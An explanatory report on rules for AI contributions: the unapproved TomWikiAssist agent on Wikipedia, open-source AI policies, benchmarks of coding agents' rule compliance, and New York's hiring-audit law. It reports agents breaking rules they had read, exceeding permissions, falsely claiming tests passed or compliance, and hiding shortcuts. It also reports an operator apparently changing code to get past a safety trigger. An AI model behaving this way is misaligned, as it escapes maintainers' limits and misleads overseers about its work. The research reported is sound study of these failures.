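### The agent that ran without permission

In early March, two weeks before the vote, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist started editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones, giving editors a specific case to worry about. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest report on the case, describes one of the new articles as a competent summary that could pass a casual review.

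Volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they flagged this agent's work as AI-generated. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first and contacted the account, which immediately replied that it was an AI agent. Lebleu then blocked the account for being an unapproved bot.

The agent was built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software for running agents autonomously. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial technology firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. In its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself. Jacobs hadn't reviewed the edits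 before they went live. The agent called the block "fair" in the post, since nobody had applied for approval.

The bot policy made the case easy to decide because Lebleu didn't need to show that any sentence was false or wait for a broader rule on AI. One editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, because people who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well.

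Jacobs probably couldn't have got that permission. The policy normally forbids unsupervised bots even to correct spelling, because their operators can't foresee every case in which the correction would be wrong. Writing an article takes far more judgement than correcting spelling, so requiring permission was in effect a ban on agents like this one.

Finding a responsible person was harder. On its user page, the agent had taken "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its contributions. This resembled the sign-off that Linux requires from a person, but no person was answerable for it. An agent can't be embarrassed by a mistake or lose a reputation it spent years building, and it may not be running when someone finds a problem.

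Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked the agent what its purpose was. The agent's answer included its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. This created a new problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other users' identities and editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct. The approval procedure avoids this by linking a bot to its operator's account before the bot makes any edits.

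Other editors tried to stop the agent directly. One posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped posting. When an editor used the string again about a week later, it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor then searched the agent's public code history and found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, and an administrator removed its access to its own talk page, the one page that blocked users can normally still edit.

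Jacobs called the ban an overreaction, and Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got". He also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so its posts are not good evidence of what it would have done on its own.

Lebleu thought Wikipedia had been lucky that this agent was open about being an agent. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, used internet connections that hid where it was running, and ignored warnings. Editors blocked that account too. In a discussion with more than 140 comments, some commenters pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so its speed and volume wouldn't give it away. The old procedure for bots relied on people noticing unapproved ones.

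### What maintainers do about too many contributions

Open-source maintainers face a similar flood of contributions, but most don't ban AI. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, voted on the question in August 2026. Members ranked eight proposals. They preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to an outright ban by 273 votes to 111, and to a proposal to reject language models "as far as practical" by 257 to 125 (Debian, 2026).

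The kind of work probably explains much of the difference from Wikipedia. A maintainer can run a program's tests, whereas an editor has to check an article's claims against its sources one by one. Debian's members are also mostly experts judging how they themselves may work, though supporters of restrictions worried about other people. One argument in Debian's *General Resolution* is that a model mixes packaging methods from different periods and invents copyright information. An experienced contributor might still find the result useful, but a newcomer wouldn't know how to fix it.

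Projects that allow AI still need some defence against bad contributions. In the 281 policies they collected, Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures of ten kinds:

| Countermeasure | Share of the 188 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing pull requests | 48.4% | Apache Flink closes those that look AI-generated and unrefined, without review |
| Banning or blocking users | 20.8% | Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit low-quality AI work |
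| Disallowing autonomous agents | 13.8% | Zed doesn't accept contributions from them |
| Seven other kinds | 17.0% | Kilo Code asks for no more than three open pull requests per person |

Some of the less common measures require prior permission. The Docusaurus project, which makes a tool for building websites, asks contributors to discuss significant changes with the team before submitting them. PocketBase went further and temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators. These are all written rules, and the study doesn't show how often maintainers enforce them.

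In January 2026, the developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, changed the incentive instead by ending payments for reports of security flaws. According to Li and colleagues, the bounty programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The share of valid reports had fallen from above 15% to below 5%, and the maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and worse human ones.

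When 15% of reports were valid, the team had to read about seven to find a real flaw, and at 5% it had to read 20. The bounty had paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so a generated report with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being valid had an expected payout of more than $11, probably more than it cost to produce. Without the bounty, people can still report flaws, but they no longer have that incentive to send reports that are unlikely to be valid. Careful researchers also lose the payment.

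### Why reviewers accept these rules

A disclosure rule works only if contributors follow it, but a maintainer can close a pull request in seconds without anyone else's cooperation. The database project rqlite says it may do so without comment if a contribution looks like "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI output. The maintainer doesn't have to prove that AI wrote the contribution or find a bug in it. A contributor who wants another chance has to show that the change is worth reading.

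Wikipedia's bot procedure also shifts work to the operator. The approvals group spends some time on each request, but only once per task, while the operator has to describe the bot, review the trial and repair any damage. In both cases, the people who benefit from the rule can enforce it themselves. Bot approval is better at keeping someone responsible, because it gives editors a named operator who must answer for future edits, whereas closing a pull request only removes the contribution.

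Vouching is closer to bot approval, because a newcomer can contribute only after someone the project already trusts has vouched for them. If the project records who vouched, a bad contribution also reflects on that person, which gives them a reason to be careful. The terminal program Ghostty instead blocks people after they submit bad AI-generated work, by putting them on a public "denouncement list" that other projects can also use. A banned person can get around such a list by opening a new account, but in a vouching system the new account would also need someone to vouch for it.

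### Newcomers, false accusations and hidden use

Vouching is hardest on people who don't know anyone in the project, and other restrictions also fall mainly on newcomers. Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, closes pull requests that are mostly AI-generated if they come from new contributors. This is a reasonable way to save time, since a regular contributor has a record that reviewers can judge, but it also affects newcomers who might become regular contributors. Hora and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how such measures affect legitimate contributors, or whether projects can sustain them.

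Allowing AI contributions could also harm newcomers. Li and colleagues report that organisers of community events have seen maintainers spend less time mentoring and more time reviewing unverified AI contributions. Future maintainers learn through beginners' tasks and code review. One policy change that Hora and colleagues recorded bans AI on issues marked as easy and supplied with instructions, presumably to reserve them for people who want to learn.

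Reviewers who judge by style will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and the share of their suspicions that are wrong depends partly on how many of the articles AI wrote. Suppose they recognise 80% of AI-written articles but also wrongly suspect 5% of human-written ones (invented figures). If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, they would correctly suspect 40 and wrongly suspect about 48, so more than half of their suspicions would be wrong. If AI wrote 300 of them, they would correctly suspect 240 and wrongly suspect 35, so about one in eight suspicions would be wrong.

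Wikipedia's guideline warns that some people write like language models, and that editors need more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions. Editors should also consider whether the text follows the core policies and what else the person has edited recently. This protects the accused, but reviewers then have to do some of the checking that the ban was supposed to spare them.

The harm from a mistake depends on the penalty. Someone whose pull request is wrongly closed can explain and try again, while someone wrongly named on Ghostty's public list could also face suspicion from other projects. Vitest, a testing tool, has a gentler rule for contributions that appear to involve no human. Maintainers label them "maybe automated", and the project closes them after three days unless a real person responds. A wrongly labelled contributor can prevent this with one reply, although a chatbot could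 write that reply too.

A ban can't do much about AI use that nobody can detect. Someone who checks generated text carefully and removes the telltale phrases will probably go undetected, but they have also done much of the work that the ban was meant to ensure. Fluent text with subtle errors is a worse problem, especially on a page that few people watch. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has tried to catch some violations earlier by warning people by default when they paste text that contains hidden markers from a major chatbot. This should help people who don't know the rule, but people who know it can remove the markers.

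Some projects address agents directly. The policy of llama.cpp, software for running language models, instructs any fully autonomous agent reading it to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This takes the maintainers almost no effort, but it works only if the agent reads the policy and follows it.

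## Whether AI agents follow the rules written for them

llama.cpp keeps its AI rules in several files. An agent that starts work there automatically loads AGENTS.md, which contains the bans and the steps reserved for people. The rules on disclosure and testing are in the contributor guide and the pull request template, where a human contributor would probably look but an agent might not. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, use the project to illustrate a general problem: a community can agree on a rule that the agent never reads.

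### A test on 106 issues

To measure how often this happens, they built a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench, published in July 2026. It contains 106 real issues from 49 projects with written AI rules. Each issue tests one of four kinds of rule:

- **Refuse:** the project doesn't accept AI contributions, so the agent should decline.
- **Disclose:** the agent must state that AI took part.
- **Verify:** the agent must run certain checks, such as the project's tests.
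- **Hand off:** the agent must leave a step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

The agent received the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. In the unaided condition, it got nothing else. In two others, the researchers added a line to AGENTS.md, either a general reminder to comply with the project's AI policy or the exact text of the rule. In the fourth, when an agent had broken the rule unaided, the researchers sent it one message naming the clause and asking it to correct its submission.

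Scripts checked the observable facts, and a language model judged the rest, citing evidence from each run's record. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent gave the ban as its reason. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs, but none of these were refusals because in each case it had failed to solve the issue or abandoned it.

The figures below are the percentage of runs that complied. The feedback rows include runs that had already complied unaided.

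| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse | Rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | Feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| Disclose | Reminder | 14 | 31 | 60 | 37 |
| Disclose | Rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
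| Disclose | Feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Verify | Unaided | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| Verify | Reminder | 48 | 8 | 84 | 46 |
| Verify | Rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| Verify | Feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand off | Feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback restored most disclosure and nearly all verification, but it rarely got an agent to withdraw banned work. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents never refused under any condition, which slightly overstates their results, since agents did refuse in rare cases.

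Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. Even zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The handoff results come from only nine or ten runs per agent, and the researchers couldn't estimate how a reminder or a quoted rule affected them. The models are also no longer the newest, since OpenAI, for example, has released GPT-6.2.

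### Finding a rule and following it

An agent can break a rule because it never saw it, or see the rule and break it anyway. It can also comply by accident. These possibilities combine as follows:

share of runs that comply = r × f + (1 − r) × h

Here r is the share of runs in which the agent sees the rule, f is how often it complies after seeing it, and h is how often it would have done the required thing anyway.

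In RepoComplianceBench, r was tiny. Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), excluding issues whose rule was in an automatically loaded file. In 242 of the 248 violations in those runs, the agent never opened that file. The unaided results therefore mostly measure h. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks 92% of the time because it usually tests its work, not because it had read the project's policy.

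Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md brings r close to one, so those rows approximate f. Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate doubled, which suggests that its main problem had been finding the rule. DeepSeek's didn't improve. Quoting the rule barely changed how often any agent ran the checks, and GPT-5.3-Codex still ran them in only 8% of runs. But a single message after the work was done got it to run them every time.

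In October, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) examined the same two failures on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, turns the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 automated checks. Four models, each running in two agent programs, worked on 500 tasks. In one setting, the prompt included the web address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them before starting. In the other, it pointed to a local file listing all the rules.

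Agents told to look up the guidelines tried to do so in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%, partly because the agent program cut off long output. The rate of attempts ranged from about 3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76% for GPT-5.6 Luna, both in the same agent program. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened them in 91.6% of runs.

| Rules | Compliance when given a web address | Compliance when given a local file |
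| --- | --- | --- |
| All categories | 56–58% | 64–67% |
| Commit conventions | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| AI contributions | 15–21% | 27–31% |

The ranges cover the two agent programs. Rules on AI contributions had the lowest compliance of all eight categories. Supplying the text of the rules eliminated most noncompliance with commit conventions, such as how to phrase a summary. Most noncompliance with the AI rules remained, so f is low as well as r for those rules.

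But the figures for AI rules are partly an artefact of the scoring. Eighteen checks concern a human contributor, such as a certificate that a person has read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't pass them, and most belong to the AI category, which contains only 37 rules. The result also depends heavily on Django, which supplied 231 of the 500 tasks.

Newer models are better at following a simple rule they are shown, but they don't do so reliably. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 86 tasks and added one rule to the end of the automatically loaded file, telling them to put a short marker comment in every Python function they added or changed. Depending on the rule's wording, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, never exceeded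 21%. A marker comment has little in common with a ban, so these figures are better evidence of how well models attend to instructions than of how well they follow AI policies.

Evidence from real projects is similarly mixed. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from agents' instruction files against commits that agents had made. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. So a maintainer who finds that agents follow a few rules learns little about whether they follow the others. These numbers are rough, because many instructions applied to only one or two commits and about three in ten of the sampled checking scripts were wrong. The method also can't check instructions like "run the linter", because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

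### Why it is harder to make an agent stop

Yang and colleagues attribute the split in their results to what each rule demands. Disclosing and testing add a step to work the agent has already done, while refusing and handing off mean giving up some or all of that work. An agent's training rewards it for resolving the issue, so it may treat stopping as failure. Yang and colleagues suggest training agents to treat a justified refusal as success, but haven't tested this.

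The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for every result. If undoing finished work were the main obstacle, agents should refuse more often when they see the ban at the start than they withdraw after feedback. GPT-5.5 did, refusing three times in 30 when the rule was quoted and never withdrawing after feedback. Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, never refusing when the rule was quoted but withdrawing seven times after feedback. The researchers also argue that more capable models resist withdrawal more, but their closest comparison is GPT-5.5's zero withdrawals in 30 against GPT-5.3-Codex's two, a difference that could easily be chance.

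The test of refusal is also strict because it counts local commits and a written description as a submission, even though the user could still decide not to send them. An agent that fixed the bug and warned its user about the ban would have been useful to both sides, but the agents usually hadn't read the policy and so couldn't give that warning.

The wording of a rule may also affect whether agents follow it. Sonnet 5 added the marker comment in 72% of sessions when the rule was a direct instruction, but in 17% when it began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". Both versions require the same action. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each type, and the difference for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

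Some agents stop when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks of this kind. Six of the models broke a rule found in an internal document in 50% to 66% of runs, but the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Stopping was easier in these tasks than with a banned contribution, because an agent could do most of the work and leave out only the forbidden part.

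### The user's request and someone else's rule

A project's ban also places conflicting demands on the agent. The user has asked for a fix, but the maintainers, who never communicate with the agent directly, don't want one from it. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this conflict. In one version of each task, the rule appeared only in a document that the task pointed to, and in the other, the user stated the same rule in the request. The user had no authority to waive the rule in either version.

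| Share of runs that broke the rule | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Agent told to keep going until finished | 43.6% | 8.5% |

Failure to find the rule explains almost none of this gap. When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule from a document, they had displayed the rule first in 98.3% of cases. In 89% of a sample of those violations, the agent had also written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

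In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. The procedure had an exception for resending payments that a bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice and reported that a signature was missing. After a second automated message to continue, the model noted what the exception was for and used the exception anyway. When the user stated the signature rule, the same model withheld the payment through six such messages.

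The pattern also appears outside office simulations. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging care for patients read the consent instructions in 76% of runs, but often broke them even after reading them.

This could also help explain why, in RepoComplianceBench, one feedback message achieved more than quoting the rule. The quotation was in a file, while the feedback arrived in the conversation, as a user's request would. The feedback also came later and named a specific mistake, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

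An agent has good reason to give the user's instructions priority, since one that obeyed everything it read would be easy to hijack by prompt injection. Dang and colleagues used an agent to compile their list of rules and told it never to obey instructions it found in a page. But an agent that applies this principle too broadly will also ignore a maintainer's legitimate rules.

Companies sometimes make the same choice by design. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages automated visitors may fetch. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that "robots.txt rules may not apply" when a ChatGPT user starts the visit.

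The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the rule in the request, much as one sentence about scope helped the permission checkers. But this works only if the user knows the rule and wants the agent to follow it. A user who doesn't know about a project's ban may lose their account over a contribution they thought was welcome, and one who knows about the ban but wants the contribution accepted has no reason to mention it. Yang and colleagues conclude that projects with bans need to enforce them outside the agent.

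### False reports

Even when an agent discloses AI use, the statement may be false. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as "Claude" or "Anthropic Claude". Feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure rate to only 55% because the statements it added often named the wrong company. Other agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used, or wrote that all tests passed without having run them.

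A maintainer would have trouble noticing any of this. A tag that names the wrong model looks as complete as a correct one, and would mislead anyone who later searched a project's history for one model's code. Wrong names are easy to prevent because the program that runs the model has the model's name and can insert it automatically, as Claude Code does with its attribution lines.

Agents' accounts of their own violations are no more reliable. Lee and colleagues examined 178 final reports from runs in which an agent had broken a rule under pressure to finish. The agent falsely claimed compliance in 60 reports and acknowledged the violation in only 67. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying thousands of subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. Models differed greatly, with Gemma 4 26B falsely claiming compliance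 in 12 of 20 reports and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of ten.

Training can change what a model discloses without improving its behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Instructions can reduce some omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reports that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced how often the models failed to report obstacles to their work, such as a missing file.

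## Audits and public notices required by law

A government can fine people who break its rules, unlike a volunteer project. Fines raise the loss from getting caught, which is F in the earlier inequality. But the government still has to catch them, and it often knows less about what people do than a project's maintainer would.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how legally required audits and public notices can go wrong. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law relies on an outside check, a public report and a notice to the people affected. A government could require any of these for AI agents too, although a tool that scores CVs isn't itself an agent.

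### What employers have to do

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer can use such a tool only if it has done the following:

1. An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer has published a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it started using the tool.
3. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer has told candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

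The auditor can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, and can't have helped develop the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors. The employer must make sure the audit happens, even if it rents the tool from a vendor that holds most of the data. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the notice can be a general statement on the employer's careers page.

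The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, and so does each missing notice. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It adds that the law doesn't specify whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so an employer can't easily predict the real cost.

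### How an impact ratio works

The audit's main result is a set of impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In an example from the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470 ÷ 0.480, or about 0.98. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

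American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

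That 0.33 depends on 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, the ratio would have been 0.44. Partly because small groups give unstable results, auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

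Auditors can also pool data from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 60 of 100 Black candidates and 40 of 100 white candidates at one company, but 20 of 100 Black candidates and 40 of 100 white candidates at another. Both groups have a pooled selection rate of 40%, so the audit reports a ratio of 1, although the ratio at the second company is 0.5. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling is one way this could happen.

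A good ratio doesn't show that a tool is useful either, since one that picked candidates at random would score close to 1. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The required calculations don't test this. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

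### A search of 391 employers

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, which turned up two more audit reports.

Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time (14 reports and 12 notices).

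These figures can't establish widespread noncompliance, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might give the score too little weight for the law to apply, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be breaking the law.

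The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. Disclosure rates in journals and software projects have the same problem, but here the rule itself causes much of it by letting each employer decide whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

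The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started looking. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

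An employer can save money by withholding a bad report. If publishing it added five percentage points to the chance of a discrimination case that would cost $2 million (invented figures), the expected cost would be $100,000. Even if every fine were the maximum of $547,500, the employer would do better to withhold the report unless the chance of a fine was above 18%. *Null Compliance* reports that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had yet submitted a complaint.

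The study's sample was limited mainly to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email. The study also took place only a few months after enforcement began, when audits were a new industry. One company's reply suggests that the law did affect behaviour. It said that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City.

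### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had identified one problem among 32 companies. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The potential violations are not legal findings, and one company could account for several.

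All 32 companies had published a bias audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Publishing audits made these employers the easiest to check, yet the city still seems to have missed most of the faults. Neither review provides much evidence about employers that had published nothing.

For those employers, the city depends on complaints. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would have limited value, because the department asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

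The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though under this law such evidence hardly ever appears unless someone looks for it.

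*Null Compliance* had criticized the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In February it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses (DCWP, 2026). So the department can act without waiting for complaints when it prioritizes an issue.

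Automated hiring wasn't one of the new leadership's first priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but none under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, still cited the Comptroller's audit as the recent development under the law.

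By the autumn AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 now seems more likely, but lawyers' advice to prepare for it isn't evidence that it has started.

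The city has added little to the law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect city employees but places no new duty on private companies. The city has a similar difficulty with its own use of AI, because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

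Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact law, which lets people challenge a hiring practice for its unequal effects without proving intent. If federal enforcement weakens, employers may be more willing to publish a ratio of 0.6 because they will have less to fear from it. Rejected applicants will also be less able to use it to challenge the employer.

### Why mandated disclosure often fails

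The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a general case against disclosure laws like these in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They wrote about disclosures such as loan terms, consumer contracts and medical consent forms, and argued that disclosure depends on a long chain of steps by different people. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, the company has to present it clearly and honestly, and the reader has to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If each of these five steps works 70% of the time (an invented figure), the whole chain works only 17% of the time.

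Better drafting doesn't necessarily help, because a fuller explanation is longer and fewer people read it. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought lawmakers kept requiring disclosures because doing so costs the government little and attracts few opponents, so a disclosure requirement can take the place of a rule that would have worked better.

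Local Law 144 fits this account well. Trained students struggled to find the required audits and notices, even after clicking through an average of more than 15 pages per website. None of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't compare the results with the bias of human recruiters, which nobody has to publish, and employers usually don't have to offer a human review anyway.

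Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more optimistic account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure can work if the information fits into decisions people already make, and if the company notices their response and has a reason to improve. On this view, the problem with Local Law 144 is where and when the information appears, because a table of ratios behind a link on a careers page doesn't help with any decision a job seeker normally makes.

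Disclosure can also work when the public ignores it. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can use the report, and an employer may learn something from having to measure its own tool. *Null Compliance* describes this as the most likely way for the law to do some good, but it depends on employers getting an audit.

### The test case of restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant grades have long been the standard example of disclosure that works. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, an A, B or C, near the entrance. Customers see the grade just before deciding whether to eat there, understand it immediately and can usually go somewhere else.

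In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the results of posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene, with revenue rising by about 5.7% at restaurants that received an A. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. This drop made the grades famous because it suggested that posting them could prevent serious illness.

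Later research did not support the finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness in Los Angeles. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors have to report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement as Los Angeles.

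Even in nearly ideal conditions for disclosure, little evidence remains that the grades improved health. They may still have affected health, and the reanalysis doesn't settle whether customers responded to them.

The grades can also be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, while in New York City a restaurant's score at one inspection did little to predict its score at the next. Hiring audits can have similar problems. The published ratios don't help anyone choose between employers if almost all of them are above 0.8, and the choice of data can change an audit's result.

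### Lighter duties in Colorado, the EU and California

Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that disclosure displaces stronger rules. In several recent AI laws, legislatures have dropped, postponed or replaced some of the heavier duties they first wrote, but mostly kept the requirements to publish and notify.

Colorado is the closest comparison with New York. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies using these systems would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. Business groups objected to the cost, and the governor, Jared Polis, asked for changes even as he signed it. The legislature first delayed the act's start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 2027.

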